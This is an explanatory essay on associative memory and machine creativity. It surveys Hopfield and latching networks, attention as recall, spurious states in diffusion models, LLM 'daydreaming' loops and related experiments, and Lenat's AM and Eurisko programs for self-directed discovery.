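A Hopfield network stops once it reaches a valley, but following a train of thought requires leaving one memory for the next. Psychologists have long suspected that creative people move between memories differently. Mednick (1962), in *The associative basis of the creative process*, explained creative thinking as forming new combinations of associated elements. He considered a combination more creative the more remote its elements were from each other.

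Given the word "table", most people think of "chair". In Mednick's theory, this association is so strong in less creative people that it crowds out others, whereas creative people have a flatter hierarchy of associations and reach "leg" or "food" more easily. Scientific American's *The Controlled Chaos of Creativity* gives this example and an item from the test Mednick built on the theory, which asks for a word that connects "fish", "mine" and "rush" (the answer is "gold"). The theory may be wrong about the hierarchies, though. *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies* (Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) describes its results as evidence for a "common path to uncommon thought", which suggests that creative people mostly go through the same associations as everyone else.

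A network can also move between memories on its own, which Alessandro Treves and colleagues call latching. *Cortical free association dynamics* (Russo and Treves, 2012) describes a model in which each unit stands for a patch of the brain's cortex and can be in one of several active states. After a single cue, the network retrieves a memory and may then jump to others, one after another. Depending on how strongly each patch holds on to its state, the jumps never start, eventually stop, or continue indefinitely.

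Basu, Orientale Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical mean-field theory of latching Potts networks*, worked out what a network needs to jump from one memory to another. It needs fatigue, meaning that the longer a unit stays in one active state, the higher the threshold for that state becomes, so the current memory gradually weakens. It also needs overlap between memories, because it has to reach another one before its activity dies out.

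The simulated network had 1,000 units, each with three active states, and two memories that used about 250 units each. In one run, the memories shared about 100 units, 80 of them in the same state. The second memory grew while the first was still active, and the units that didn't have to change kept their state as the others switched. In another run, the memories shared about 200 units but only 10 in the same state, and the first memory faded almost completely before the second appeared. When the two memories were too similar, the network could alternate between them forever.

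Fatigue alone isn't enough. If units have only one active state, as in a network of simple on-off neurons, one memory at this level of activity can push the network towards another only if the two share more than half of their active units, and unrelated memories typically share about a quarter. Basu and colleagues found that transitions in such networks are weak and happen only after the first memory has mostly died away.

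They also tested the network with about 80 stored memories instead of two. It still jumped between memories that had many units in the same state. In one case where very few units were in the same state, the second memory's peak overlap with the network's activity fell from 0.90 to 0.22, so the network typically didn't reach that memory. If this holds more generally, a network that stores many memories will move between similar ones and lose the remote associations that Mednick thought mattered most.

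Latching also moves between memories that are already stored. The order may be new, and two memories may come up together for the first time, but a separate process has to combine them. Programs that pair notes from a language model's memory are meant to do this.

### Attention as a form of recall

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain an operation that is mathematically very close to recall in a modern Hopfield network. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, traces the connection. The classical network is limited because its memories interfere with each other. In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield proposed a more general energy,

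$$E(x) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} F(\xi^\mu \cdot x),$$

which is the classical one, up to constants, if $F$ squares its input. A steeper $F$ lets the best match dominate. With $F(z) = z^n$, the number of patterns that a network of $N$ units can store grows as $N^{n-1}$, and with an exponential $F$ it grows exponentially in $N$.

A later version of this energy, by Ramsauer and colleagues, leads to the update

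$$x^{\text{new}} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{K} w_\mu \xi^\mu, \qquad w_\mu = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \xi^\mu \cdot x)}{\sum_\nu \exp(\beta\, \xi^\nu \cdot x)}.$$

The network compares the cue with every memory, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the memories. Attention does the same with text. The model compares each position's query with the key of every position it can see, then uses the resulting weights to average the corresponding values.

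$\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favor the stored pattern that best matches the cue. The cue from before, $A$ with a mistake in unit 4, has products of 6, 2 and 2 with $A$, $B$ and $C$. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are about 96%, 2% and 2%, so the network practically recalls $A$. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are about 43%, 29% and 29%. If we keep repeating the update with $\beta = 0.1$, the network settles on the equal average of all three patterns, which was never stored either.

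So attention routinely blends stored items, and a language model does this many times for each word it writes. But the analogy applies only to attention, which is one component of a transformer. A transformer learns its keys and values separately, whereas in the associative memory the stored memories serve as both. It also applies attention once per layer instead of repeating the step until the result stops changing. Pham points out that a whole transformer isn't guaranteed to lower an energy as it runs. Attention also blends internal codes for pieces of text, and later layers may turn the blend into something quite different from an average.

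### Image generators that fail to recall

Researchers have also found never-stored states in trained generators, where they seem to mark the point at which a model stops copying. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The researchers treat training as storing images in memory and generation as trying to recall one.

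The comparison is exact in an idealised case. If a diffusion model fits its $K$ training images perfectly, its energy at a noise level with variance $s$ is

$$E(x) = -2s \log \sum_{\mu=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \xi^\mu \rVert^2}{2s}\right),$$

which has the same form as the energy of a modern Hopfield network, with noise in the role of temperature. With two training images and little noise, there are two valleys, one at each image. With enough noise, they merge into a single valley between the two.

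Real models don't fit their data perfectly, so Pham and colleagues trained some to see what happens, starting with points on a circle. A model trained on two points reproduced those points. With nine, it began to form valleys where there was no training point, and with 1,000 it had learned the whole circle.

They then used four image collections (digits, clothes, churches and mixed everyday objects), with 38 training sets of different sizes for each. For every model, they generated four times as many images as it had been trained on and sorted them by looking for near-duplicates. They classed an image as memorised if it matched a training image, spurious if it matched only other generated images, and generalised if it matched nothing. "Spurious" is the usual term for a stable state that nobody stored.

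The models mostly copied when trained on few images, but nearly every output was different when they were trained on many. Spurious images were most common at intermediate numbers of training images. For example, one model repeatedly produced a shirt with a single sleeve, although its training set contained only shirts with two sleeves or none. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes generalisation as a failure to store all the data as memories.

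The shirt looks like a mixture, but Pham and colleagues don't claim that spurious images are generally mixtures of training images. The sorting also depends on how many images are generated, because a rare duplicate is easy to miss. When they doubled the number, they found more spurious images, though the overall pattern stayed the same. According to Pham's thesis, spurious states mark the start of generalisation, but nobody has proved that they cause it.

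In the thesis, Pham found a similar transition in text. Pham trained diffusion language models on increasing amounts of data, replaced some words in a sentence at random and checked whether the models could restore them. As the training set grew, the models got worse at restoring sentences they had trained on and better at restoring sentences they had never seen, until they did equally well on both. So a model can have a basin of attraction around a sentence that was not in its training data. But people wrote those sentences, which came from the same kind of text as the training data, so this is evidence of generalisation only within the training distribution.

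### Finding connections among known facts

Useful ideas usually have to meet particular conditions, unlike a one-sleeved shirt, which only has to be new. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built small tasks in which a model has to find new connections between facts it has memorised, and a program can check every answer. They were inspired by combinational creativity, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline has to connect two things that otherwise have little to do with each other.

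In the simplest task, there are five "parents" with 500 "children" each, and the model must produce two children followed by the parent they share. The model is never given the whole family tree and must infer it from training examples. The 50,000 training examples cover at most 8% of the more than 600,000 possible sibling pairs, which leaves most pairs to discover. In a harder task, the model must find three points in a network that are all linked to each other.

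The score for a set $T$ of outputs is

$$\text{score}(T) = \frac{\text{number of different outputs in } T \text{ that are valid and not in the training set}}{|T|}.$$

In one of the paper's illustrations, a model produces eight outputs. Three are invalid, two are copied from the training set, and one repeats an earlier output. The remaining two count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25.

Models trained in the standard way, to predict the next piece of text, did poorly, mostly because they repeated training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues think the order of the output caused this. The sensible method is to choose a parent first and then any two of its children, which requires learning only 2,500 links. But the parent comes last in the text, so during training the model is given both children before it has to predict the parent. It can look up the parent they share, and never learns to choose one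 in advance. It must then learn which children can follow which others, and there are hundreds of times as many pairs as links.

They compared this with training methods that make the model predict several pieces of text together. One method removes the correct earlier pieces from the model's input so that it can't use the shortcut. This raised the score of a language model with two billion parameters nearly fivefold on both discovery tasks. Small diffusion models for text also scored up to five times as high as standard models of similar size.

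If the explanation is right, putting the parent first should help standard training, and it did. But the model still scored well below one trained with the other method on the original order, so the shortcut probably isn't the full explanation.

Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random string in front of each training example. Given new random strings, the trained model produced varied and original answers even when it always chose the most likely next piece of text. They don't know why this works, since the strings have nothing to do with the examples.

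These experiments show that a model can store all the relevant facts and still rarely connect them in new ways, because of how it was trained. They don't establish an upper limit on what language models can do, since the models were tiny by current standards and couldn't reason in writing before answering. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between training methods to shrink with more data. On a realistic task, summarising news articles, the gain in variety was slight and limited to some of the larger models.

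Even the best of these models didn't invent a task. It learned from the training examples what kind of connection to look for, and the researchers' program, which had the full family tree, determined which answers were valid.

The Hopfield network has no such program. We could try to give it one by letting units 1 to 4 describe a goal and units 5 to 8 describe how to tell whether it has been reached. $A$, $B$ and $C$ are then complete tasks. $M$ combines the goal $(+,+,+,-)$ with the test $(+,-,-,-)$, and neither half occurs in any stored pattern. Everything in $M$ comes from the stored patterns, and it is stable because each unit agrees with its input, but the update rule does not ensure that the new test measures the new goal. For example, if the three tasks were to bake a loaf, build a raft and paint a fence, the network might settle on the goal of making a loaf that floats and a test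 of whether the loaf is dry, which would not show whether it floats.

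## Do pairings of stored memories produce ideas worth pursuing?

A memory that blends stored items will produce a lot of nonsense, such as the floating loaf. One remedy is to make many combinations and keep only the good ones. *LLM Daydreaming* (Gwern Branwen, 2025) proposed that language models do this constantly in the background. People seem to do something similar when a pun or a forgotten worry comes to mind while they are busy with something else.

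### The daydreaming loop

Gwern's loop needs a store of notes and a language model that plays two roles:

1. Draw two notes from the store at random.
2. Ask the model, as generator, for a connection between them that isn't obvious. The prompt suggests where to look, for example whether the notes describe the same problem in different fields.
3. Ask the model again, as critic, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
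4. If the scores are high enough, add the result to the store as a new note.
5. Go back to step 1.

Gwern thinks this could work because judging is easier than generating. Most people can laugh at a pun they would never have thought of.

Each success also adds a note to the store, which creates more pairs to try. A store of $n$ notes contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 1,000 notes make 499,500 pairs, and one more note adds another 1,000. If more than one new pair in 1,000 leads to a success, each success leads to more than one further success on average, and the store grows faster and faster. The loop can also combine three notes, even though it draws only two at a time. If two of the three produce something worth storing, a later draw can pair the result with the third. The loop misses only those combinations in which no two notes produce anything worth storing without the third.

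But this argument is based on the number of pairs, regardless of their value. Because a new note comes from two old ones, many of its pairs may repeat what is already in the store, and the success rate may fall as the store grows. A worthless note that the critic accepts also adds 1,000 pairs.

The loop is expensive because most pairs produce no useful ideas. Gwern guesses that it could cost up to 20 times as much as the work users ask for, based on how much background thinking people seem to do. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight. Pairing only notes related to a user's work would be cheaper, but it might exclude the distant pairs that matter most.

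Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* starts from the puzzle of why no language model seemed to have made a major breakthrough by 2025, even though tens of millions of people had made serious use of them. Even then, a commenter in a forum thread on the essay objected that models had already produced a few insights, and that the question was how reliably they could do it. After the results of 2026, such as the refutation of Erdős's conjecture and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that premise no longer holds. These results also show that a model can make a breakthrough without a daydreaming loop, at least when people have already posed the problem. The essay opens with Picasso's complaint that computers are useless because "They can only give you answers", and that part of the argument still stands, because both results answered questions that people had posed.

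### Do random pairings help?

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested whether random associations make ideas more original by asking people and seven language models to design products, either taking inspiration from a random source or addressing an unmet need. The random source reliably made people's ideas more original. The models' ideas were more original than people's overall, but the random source gave the models no overall benefit. More distant sources led to more original ideas from both, and the highest-rated models benefited if the source was remote enough. Perhaps models already draw on remote material when they answer an ordinary request, while people need to be prompted to do so.

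A smaller experiment, reported in *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026), also found no benefit. Claude Opus 5 developed ideas from ordinary requests, from pairs of distant concepts and from even stranger inputs. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each idea with the nearest thing that already existed. The ordinary requests did at least as well as the unusual inputs. With only about 15 ideas of each kind and two models from the same company, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

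### Connecting findings from different fields

*Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) describes a system called Sapience that comes close to Gwern's loop. It stores scientific findings as short claims, each labeled with a field and a level of confidence. It then shows a language model claims from different fields, asks it for mechanisms the claims share, and stores the answers as new claims. In one example, Sapience matches a finding about how drugs act on proteins with one about how materials change phase, because in both cases the parts respond together once they pass a threshold.

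Sapience calculates its confidence in a new connection by multiplying the sources' confidences, so claims at 0.9 and 0.8 produce a connection at 0.72. Two connections at 0.72 would produce one at about 0.52. Under this rule, confidence falls as the loop builds on its own results, and Gwern's count of pairs doesn't account for this decline.

To test whether the connections were real, Zahn and colleagues compared five pairs of fields with known connections to five random re-pairings. A language-model judge accepted the connections for all five true pairs, but for at most one of the scrambled pairs. If one scrambled pair did pass, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about one time in 20. So the system probably doesn't find a convincing link between just any two fields.

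In a separate comparison, pairing across fields did no better than staying within one. The judge accepted 100% of the connections from each, and 93% of those produced when a model simply read the claims together. Zahn and colleagues therefore withdrew an earlier headline result that had favoured cross-field pairing.

Another of their controls shows how much the results depend on the critic. The judge rated 46.7% of the connections between related fields as genuine, but also 44.0% of those between supposedly unrelated fields, which turned out to belong to the same broader disciplines. When the researchers chose fields with almost nothing in common, such as medieval history and the dynamics of galaxies, the rate fell to 8.9%.

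Even accepting 8.9% of bad pairs is far too many for a loop that draws pairs at random. Suppose one pair in 1,000 has a worthwhile connection, so that 100,000 pairs include 100 good ones. A critic with these rates would accept about 47 of the good pairs and about 8,900 of the rest. Only about one stored note in 190 would be good, and the loop would then draw its next pairs mostly from false connections. Gwern also warns that a search this long will keep going until it finds something the critic wrongly accepts.

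Choosing pairs by similarity might help. Zahn and colleagues looked at 35 historical discoveries that connected two fields, and compared them with random cross-field pairs from 50,000 papers. The discoveries were around the 99.8th percentile for similarity. If future discoveries are like past ones, a system could save a lot of work by concentrating on pairs that are unusually similar for two different fields. But this doesn't show that Sapience could have made the discoveries, because its language model had probably read about them. A fairer test would give it only findings from before a certain date and check its connections against later research.

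Stronger models seem to find more new connections. On 15 problems, Zahn and colleagues' judge found a genuinely new connection in no answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, four from Sonnet 4.6 and eight from Opus 4.7. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that only the highest-rated models benefited from remote sources. Newer models may do better, but we can't tell from these counts how many of the connections are worth pursuing.

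### Training a model on the connections

Zahn and colleagues' other system, DREAMS, trains a language model on material that connects different fields. It leaves the model's original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small correction to them. For each matrix of weights $W$, the adapter adds

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows a more complex correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, and an adapter of rank 256 for it has about 2.1 million.

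The researchers trained each model with and without the connecting material, then compared how many test questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Adapter rank | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 192 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | +5.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 256 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 256 | −0.9 |

Of these, only the 5.64-point gain is clearly different from zero. It came from a model with 8 billion weights, and the two models with 70 billion or more showed no gain.

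About 2.2 of the 5.64 points came from the trained model getting stuck repeating itself less often, which leaves a gain of 3.4 to 4.0. The connections themselves seem to matter, since the same amount of training on randomly shuffled pairings gained only 1.7 points. But the effect disappeared when the researchers doubled the training from 141 steps to 282. Among other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B improved in all nine runs and Mistral-7B got worse in all nine. Overall, the results show a modest gain for some small models under particular settings.

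The test questions also have little to do with discovery, because a model could do better on them without having any new ideas. The gain was largest on questions meant to test whether skills carry over between fields. In one, a user asks for help with the word "hi", and the model passes by replying helpfully. The model also scored 14.5 points higher on school mathematics problems than the same model trained without the connecting material.

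Zahn and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why combining fields should help and rehearsing one field shouldn't. They propose that the gain $G$ from training on fields $A$ and $B$ together satisfies

$$G \le I(D_A; D_B \mid \theta) - \text{red}(D_A;\theta) - \text{red}(D_B;\theta).$$

Here $I$ is the information the two fields share beyond what the model $\theta$ already contains, and $\text{red}$ is what the model already knows about each field. To show that rehearsal can't help, the researchers set $\text{red}(D;\theta)$ equal to $H(D \mid \theta)$, the uncertainty about $D$ that remains given the model. But that uncertainty is large when the model knows little, the opposite of what $\text{red}$ is supposed to measure. Under the same definition, the right-hand side for two different fields becomes $-H(D_A, D_B \mid \theta)$, which is never positive, so combining fields could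 never help either. The researchers offer the argument as an interpretation of their results, and the experiments don't depend on it.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) also give a model an offline "dreaming" phase, in which it generates its own training material while randomly chosen parts of the network mix in unrelated knowledge. Gwern's 2025 remark that no language-model system did anything like this is therefore out of date. Zahn and colleagues report that dreaming raised accuracy on a test of absorbing new facts from 36.2% to 46.2%, but in a finer comparison the random mixing contributed only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit apparently came from other parts of the process.

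### Interrupting a model's own text

We could let a model keep writing and see where its associations lead, instead of choosing pairs. Ono Filho did this with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each run began with a single sentence, such as one about a baker whose count of the loaves changes every morning. The software then prevented the model from ending the text before it had written 4,500 word-pieces.

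The models fell into repetition or boilerplate within a few hundred word-pieces. One run repeated "Highly recommended" for 2,000 word-pieces, and another turned into the answer key for an English exam.

Ono Filho first added a penalty for repetition. If a word-piece had occurred $m$ times in the last 512, the software divided its probability by $1.15^m$. This resembles fatigue in a latching network, where a memory weakens the longer it stays active. Ono Filho then inserted the start of a new subject every few hundred word-pieces, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Claude Opus 5 scored short passages of the model's own writing for surprise, from 0 to 10. The average was 0.45 for the model alone, 1.60 with the penalty, and 3.02 with both the penalty and a new subject every 150 word-pieces.

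The interruptions added about 1.4 points to what the penalty achieved, or about 1.2 excluding passages the model had copied from its own earlier text. Inserting a paragraph break instead had no detectable effect, which suggests that the gain comes from the new subject. Ono Filho confirmed the gain in a replication on ten new opening sentences, with the comparison fixed in advance, and measured it at 1.5 points, or 0.8 without the copied passages.

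Copying was a serious problem for measuring associations. Ono Filho rotated through the same four interruptions, and when one recurred, the model often repeated what it had written after it the last time. With an interruption every 150 to 300 word-pieces, 65% to 80% of the passages that followed were mostly copies. The judge saw only the previous 600 word-pieces, so it often mistook a copied passage for a clever link to earlier material. Excluding the copies reduced the interruptions' apparent gain in connection score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

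The interruptions also worked at least as well when the software deleted everything except the opening sentence and the new subject. If the surprise had come from associations with the model's earlier text, deleting it should have lowered the scores. The model's associations apparently started from the new subject, which Ono Filho had supplied.

The surprising passages did not combine into good texts. When the judge read whole texts, no condition averaged more than 2.5 out of 10 on any measure, and the interrupted texts read like a series of restarts. Ono Filho also tried a critic that could cancel an interruption if the current passage was good enough to continue. It cancelled 40 of 300 interruptions, but neither the passages nor the whole texts improved.

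### More attempts, but no better ones

Judging stories is partly a matter of taste, so Ono Filho also used a problem where a program can measure success. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The model wrote rules for choosing a bin, and a program tested them on items the model hadn't seen.

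When the software inserted a suggestion to try a new angle every 300 word-pieces, the model wrote 9.2 working rules per run, compared with 2.0 without interruptions. Many were duplicates, but the number of different working rules still rose from 1.8 to 5.1 per run. The best rule was no better, however. Under each condition, at most one run in 20 beat best fit, a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room.

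Deleting the earlier text at each interruption helped more runs match best fit (15 out of 20 instead of 7) but didn't help them surpass it. Ono Filho leaves open whether interruptions would lead to better rules if a program repeatedly selected the best candidates and had the model build on them.

Unusual wording didn't lead to better ideas either. Ono Filho built a sampler that favours words far in meaning from the recent text, as long as they are still reasonably probable. Each candidate $t$ gets the score

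$$\log P(t \mid \text{context}) + \lambda z(t),$$

where $z(t)$ measures how far the candidate is from the recent text, compared with the other candidates, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the sampler favours distance. Ono Filho tried it on OLMo-2-13B, whose training data are public, so it was possible to search them for every short sequence that the model wrote. The share of four-word sequences that were missing from the data rose from 21.5% to 45.5% at the strongest setting. The share of outputs that copied eight or more words in a row fell from 80% to 20%.

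By the simplest test, the text had moved well away from the training data. But when Ono Filho used the sampler with other models, it had no detectable effect on how surprising a judge found their stories, and it didn't lead to better rules for bin packing. The story comparison was too small to rule out an effect of half a point, but doubling the novelty of the wording clearly didn't improve the ideas by a comparable amount.

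### From an idea to a task

A new, well-written idea may not suggest a task to pursue. *ReMIND* (Sato, 2026) describes a system that takes a pair of concepts through four stages. It writes a conventional answer ("wake"), writes others with much more randomness ("dream"), picks out one new idea ("judge"), and turns that idea into a coherent text ("rewake"). In one run about time and space, the word "pulley" appeared in the dream text. The judge stage extracted the idea that time acts as a pulley that rotates paths through space, and the rewake stage developed it into a theory.

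A language model gave this theory 5 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 3 for the conventional answer. Across all runs, the gain in novelty depended on the models and the subject. One of the three subjects showed little gain, perhaps because the conventional answers already scored highly. All the scores came from one language model, so people might rate the ideas differently.

Another of ReMIND's ideas is much closer to being a task than the pulley theory, which has neither a stated goal nor a stated observation that would count against it. The goal here is to add raised knots and stitches to the edges of tiles that form never-repeating patterns, so that the tiles fit together only where the rules of the pattern allow. Someone could test this by making the tiles, trying every pair of edges, and counting how many forbidden pairs fit.

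A task needs both a description of the goal, $z_g$, and a measure of progress, $R_g$. An association may suggest the description, but the measure usually takes extra work, and it has to measure the right thing. For the tiles, counting the knots would be an easier test than trying the edges, but it wouldn't show whether the tiles enforce the pattern.

Gwern's critic checks whether an idea could lead to a testable hypothesis, a product or a solution to a problem. This check is useful, but it doesn't produce a test. The loop could instead require the generator to state a goal and a test with each connection. It could then run the test where possible and store the result with the idea. The generator can make its own test too easy, so something else should check that passing the test would mean reaching the goal. For bin packing, Ono Filho had supplied both the goal and the program that counted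 the bins.

A system also needs a reason to choose one task over another. As a rough rule, a task is worth attempting if

$$pV > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is the value of succeeding and $C$ is the cost of trying. A task with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 hours is worth up to ten hours of work, or more if a failed attempt would also teach the system something. Whether language models can estimate these quantities well is a separate question, but a random pairing doesn't supply them.

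*SCM* (2026), which describes a memory system for language models, gives an example in which the system has stored that a user works in healthcare, studies anatomy and enjoys hiking. A random walk through its memory can connect anatomy to hiking by way of physical fitness. The benchmark covers only facts that the user stated, so it doesn't test whether such connections are useful. The system could turn this one into a task by setting the goal of teaching the user which leg muscles work hardest on a climb, then checking the result with a quiz after the next hike. If the user already knew the answers, the goal and the test would still make sense, but the task would not be worth pursuing.

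## How did the first programs that set their own tasks work, and why did they stall?

AM was the earliest clear case of a program that found its own tasks by moving through a memory. It needed a stated reason for every task, which a random walk from anatomy to hiking does not provide. *AM*, Lenat's (1976) doctoral thesis at Stanford, describes how the program explored elementary mathematics with no problem to solve. It started with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality. Number was not among them, but the program worked its way to multiplication and the primes.

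### Concepts, rules and an agenda

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with about 25 labelled slots for details such as its definition, examples and worth. Many slots pointed to other concepts. The frame for prime numbers, for instance, listed "numbers" under generalisations and "odd primes" under specialisations. Most slots started empty, and every empty slot was a possible task, such as "fill in examples of sets".

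AM was guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that pair a condition with an action. The thesis lists 242 of them. A rule could fill in a slot, create a new concept, or add a task to the agenda, AM's list of things to do. Lenat attached each rule to a concept. To work on a task, AM collected the rules attached to the task's concept, then followed links to that concept's generalisations and collected their rules too. A person could read these links one by one, unlike the associations inside a language model.

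A rule that proposed a task also had to supply a reason, with a rating from 0 to 1,000. AM combined the ratings $R_i$ with the worth of the action $A$, the slot $F$ and the concept $C$:

$$\text{priority} = \min\left(1, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}{1000}\right) \times (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C).$$

Lenat illustrates the formula with the task of checking examples of primes. The action has a worth of 100, the slot 700 and the concept 800, so the part in brackets comes to 630. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a first factor of 0.648, and the priority is 408. A task therefore moved up the agenda when several rules proposed it for different reasons. AM always took the task with the highest priority and gave it about one second of computing for every ten points, or about 41 seconds in this example.

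### From equality to prime numbers

Lenat printed the list of tasks from one especially good run, so we can follow the route to the primes.

At task 41, AM tried to find examples of equality and had great difficulty. In one test, only two of 244 random pairs of lists were equal. One of AM's rules was that if a relation is very rarely true, a slightly less restrictive one might be more interesting. This rule led AM to propose generalising equality, and at task 42 it loosened the definition in several ways. One of the new relations held whenever two structures had the same size.

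AM now had a strict relation and a looser version of it. One of its starting concepts, called Canonize, looks for a function $f$ that connects such a pair:

$$\text{same-size}(x, y) \iff \text{equal}(f(x), f(y)).$$

The function that AM built at task 44 turns any structure into a bag (a collection that can contain the same item more than once) of identical symbols. Every structure with three elements becomes (T, T, T), whatever the elements are. AM made a concept of these bags, which the person watching the run named "Numbers".

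The next tasks restricted operations on bags to the new concept. Combining (T, T) and (T, T, T) into one bag gives (T, T, T, T, T), which is addition. AM found multiplication at task 57, while filling in examples of a concept that builds new operations from old ones. One of these operations takes two bags and copies the second once for each element of the first, so bags of two and three Ts give a bag of six. AM later reached multiplication in other ways, including repeated addition, and these coincidences raised the concept's worth.

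Another rule is to examine the inverse of any interesting operation. At task 90, AM inverted multiplication to get an operation that finds every bag of numbers with a given product. For 12, the bags are (12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (2, 2, 3). Checking examples of this operation led AM to combine it with union, which pools the contents of the bags. For 12, this gives 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which are all its divisors except 1.

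The last step used a rule that creates a concept for the inputs on which an operation gives an extreme result. Very small sets counted as extreme, so at task 149 AM defined the numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one. The numbers with two divisors are the primes. By task 161, AM had conjectured that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three. In another run, this connection raised the worth of the two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600.

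Nobody had asked AM to look for numbers with two divisors, so it came up with that goal itself. But Lenat had written all the rules, and it is hard to rule out that they encoded a path to mathematics he already knew. He tried to guard against this by leaving out any rule that would lead to only one discovery. During the run, the user also supplied better procedures for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors, because AM's own were slow.

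Lenat tested how much AM's discoveries depended on its starting concepts and ratings. When he removed equality, AM never rediscovered it and never reached numbers. It spent its time on boring facts about different kinds of lists and bags. When he instead gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM made mostly the same discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. Picking at random from the top 20 tasks also slowed it by a factor of about three. The concepts and rules seem to have determined what AM could discover, while the ratings mainly affected how quickly it did so. Lenat ran only a few such experiments, though, and began them as a diversion from writing the thesis.

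### Why AM ran out of good tasks

A typical run lasted about 200 tasks and one hour of processor time. By then AM had around 300 concepts and had run out of memory, but its performance had started to decline before that. Lenat judged about 25 of the new concepts to be successes, another 100 acceptable and 60 failures.

The agenda never emptied, because every new concept brought more blank slots, but the tasks became less worthwhile. For instance, AM had a rule for composing two operations. Composition is itself an operation, so AM composed it with itself. Doing this again gives an operation that chains five other operations together, which is new but almost completely useless.

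Lenat thought AM stalled because it could invent new concepts but not good rules for what to do with them. He had written rules for sets, but when AM worked on numbers, it often had to use rules about objects in general, and its guidance became less specific the further it went. At most, it could create a rule by filling in a template, such as a rule that conjectures linking primes to division are likely to be interesting.

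Writing better rules was difficult partly because AM stored a rule's condition as code in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used. The condition could be almost any piece of Lisp code, and AM had no good way to analyse or build such code. Lenat also thought heuristics were mostly "compiled hindsight", meaning that people learn which approaches work in a field by working in it, but AM had to judge new concepts before it had that experience.

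AM's tests of success were also uneven. It could check a proposed example by running the concept's definition, but it could not prove conjectures, so it tested them only on the examples it had found. At task 220, it concluded that whenever a product is a perfect square, the numbers multiplied are perfect squares too. This is false, since $2 \times 8 = 16$, but AM had found only a few examples, none of them counterexamples. The mistake did no harm in that run.

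Nearly everything AM found was already known. It kept exploring numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, although Lenat had considered this a waste of time. The idea was new to Lenat, who developed it further by hand and then learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915. Apart from a minor result about approximating angles with sums of primes, AM was at best psychologically creative, in Boden's terms.

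### Turning the rules into concepts

If AM stalled for lack of new rules, an obvious remedy is to let the program work on its rules as it works on sets and numbers. Lenat began a successor on this principle in 1976. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reports that this was much harder than he had expected, because the operations that had produced good new mathematical concepts from old ones almost always made good rules useless.

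He therefore changed how the program stored a rule. Each rule in Eurisko was a frame with dozens of slots, rather than a single block of Lisp code, and different kinds of condition and action had separate slots. One slot might hold a quick test of whether the rule could be relevant, another a more careful test, and another the conjecture to propose if both tests succeeded. A rule could now examine and modify other rules. Each type of slot also had its own frame, so Eurisko could invent new types.

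Lenat first gave Eurisko about 200 mathematical concepts. In 500 hours it considered another thousand, of which 200 proved interesting, both by its own measures and to people who inspected them. These 200 included eleven useful new rules and seven new types of slot. One of the rules was that if a program is going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko derived this from cases like multiplication, which is quick, while its inverse, finding all the factorisations, is slow. The rule is sensible but not specific to number theory, and Eurisko found no powerful new rules for number theory or set theory. Lenat suggests that elementary mathematics may be too thoroughly explored for a program to find much by simple induction and analogy.

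Eurisko's best-known success came in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game between fleets of spaceships. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts for the game by hand and supplied a reasonable first fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the design, simulated battles between the old and new fleets, and tried to extract design rules from the differences between winners and losers. One was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it.

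Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly all the other players brought about 20 ships, each with a huge gun. Eurisko's fleet won, and after the organisers changed the rules, a very different Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited oddities in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to fight at full strength. No real navy could use this solution, but it was new, and the game's designers had overlooked it.

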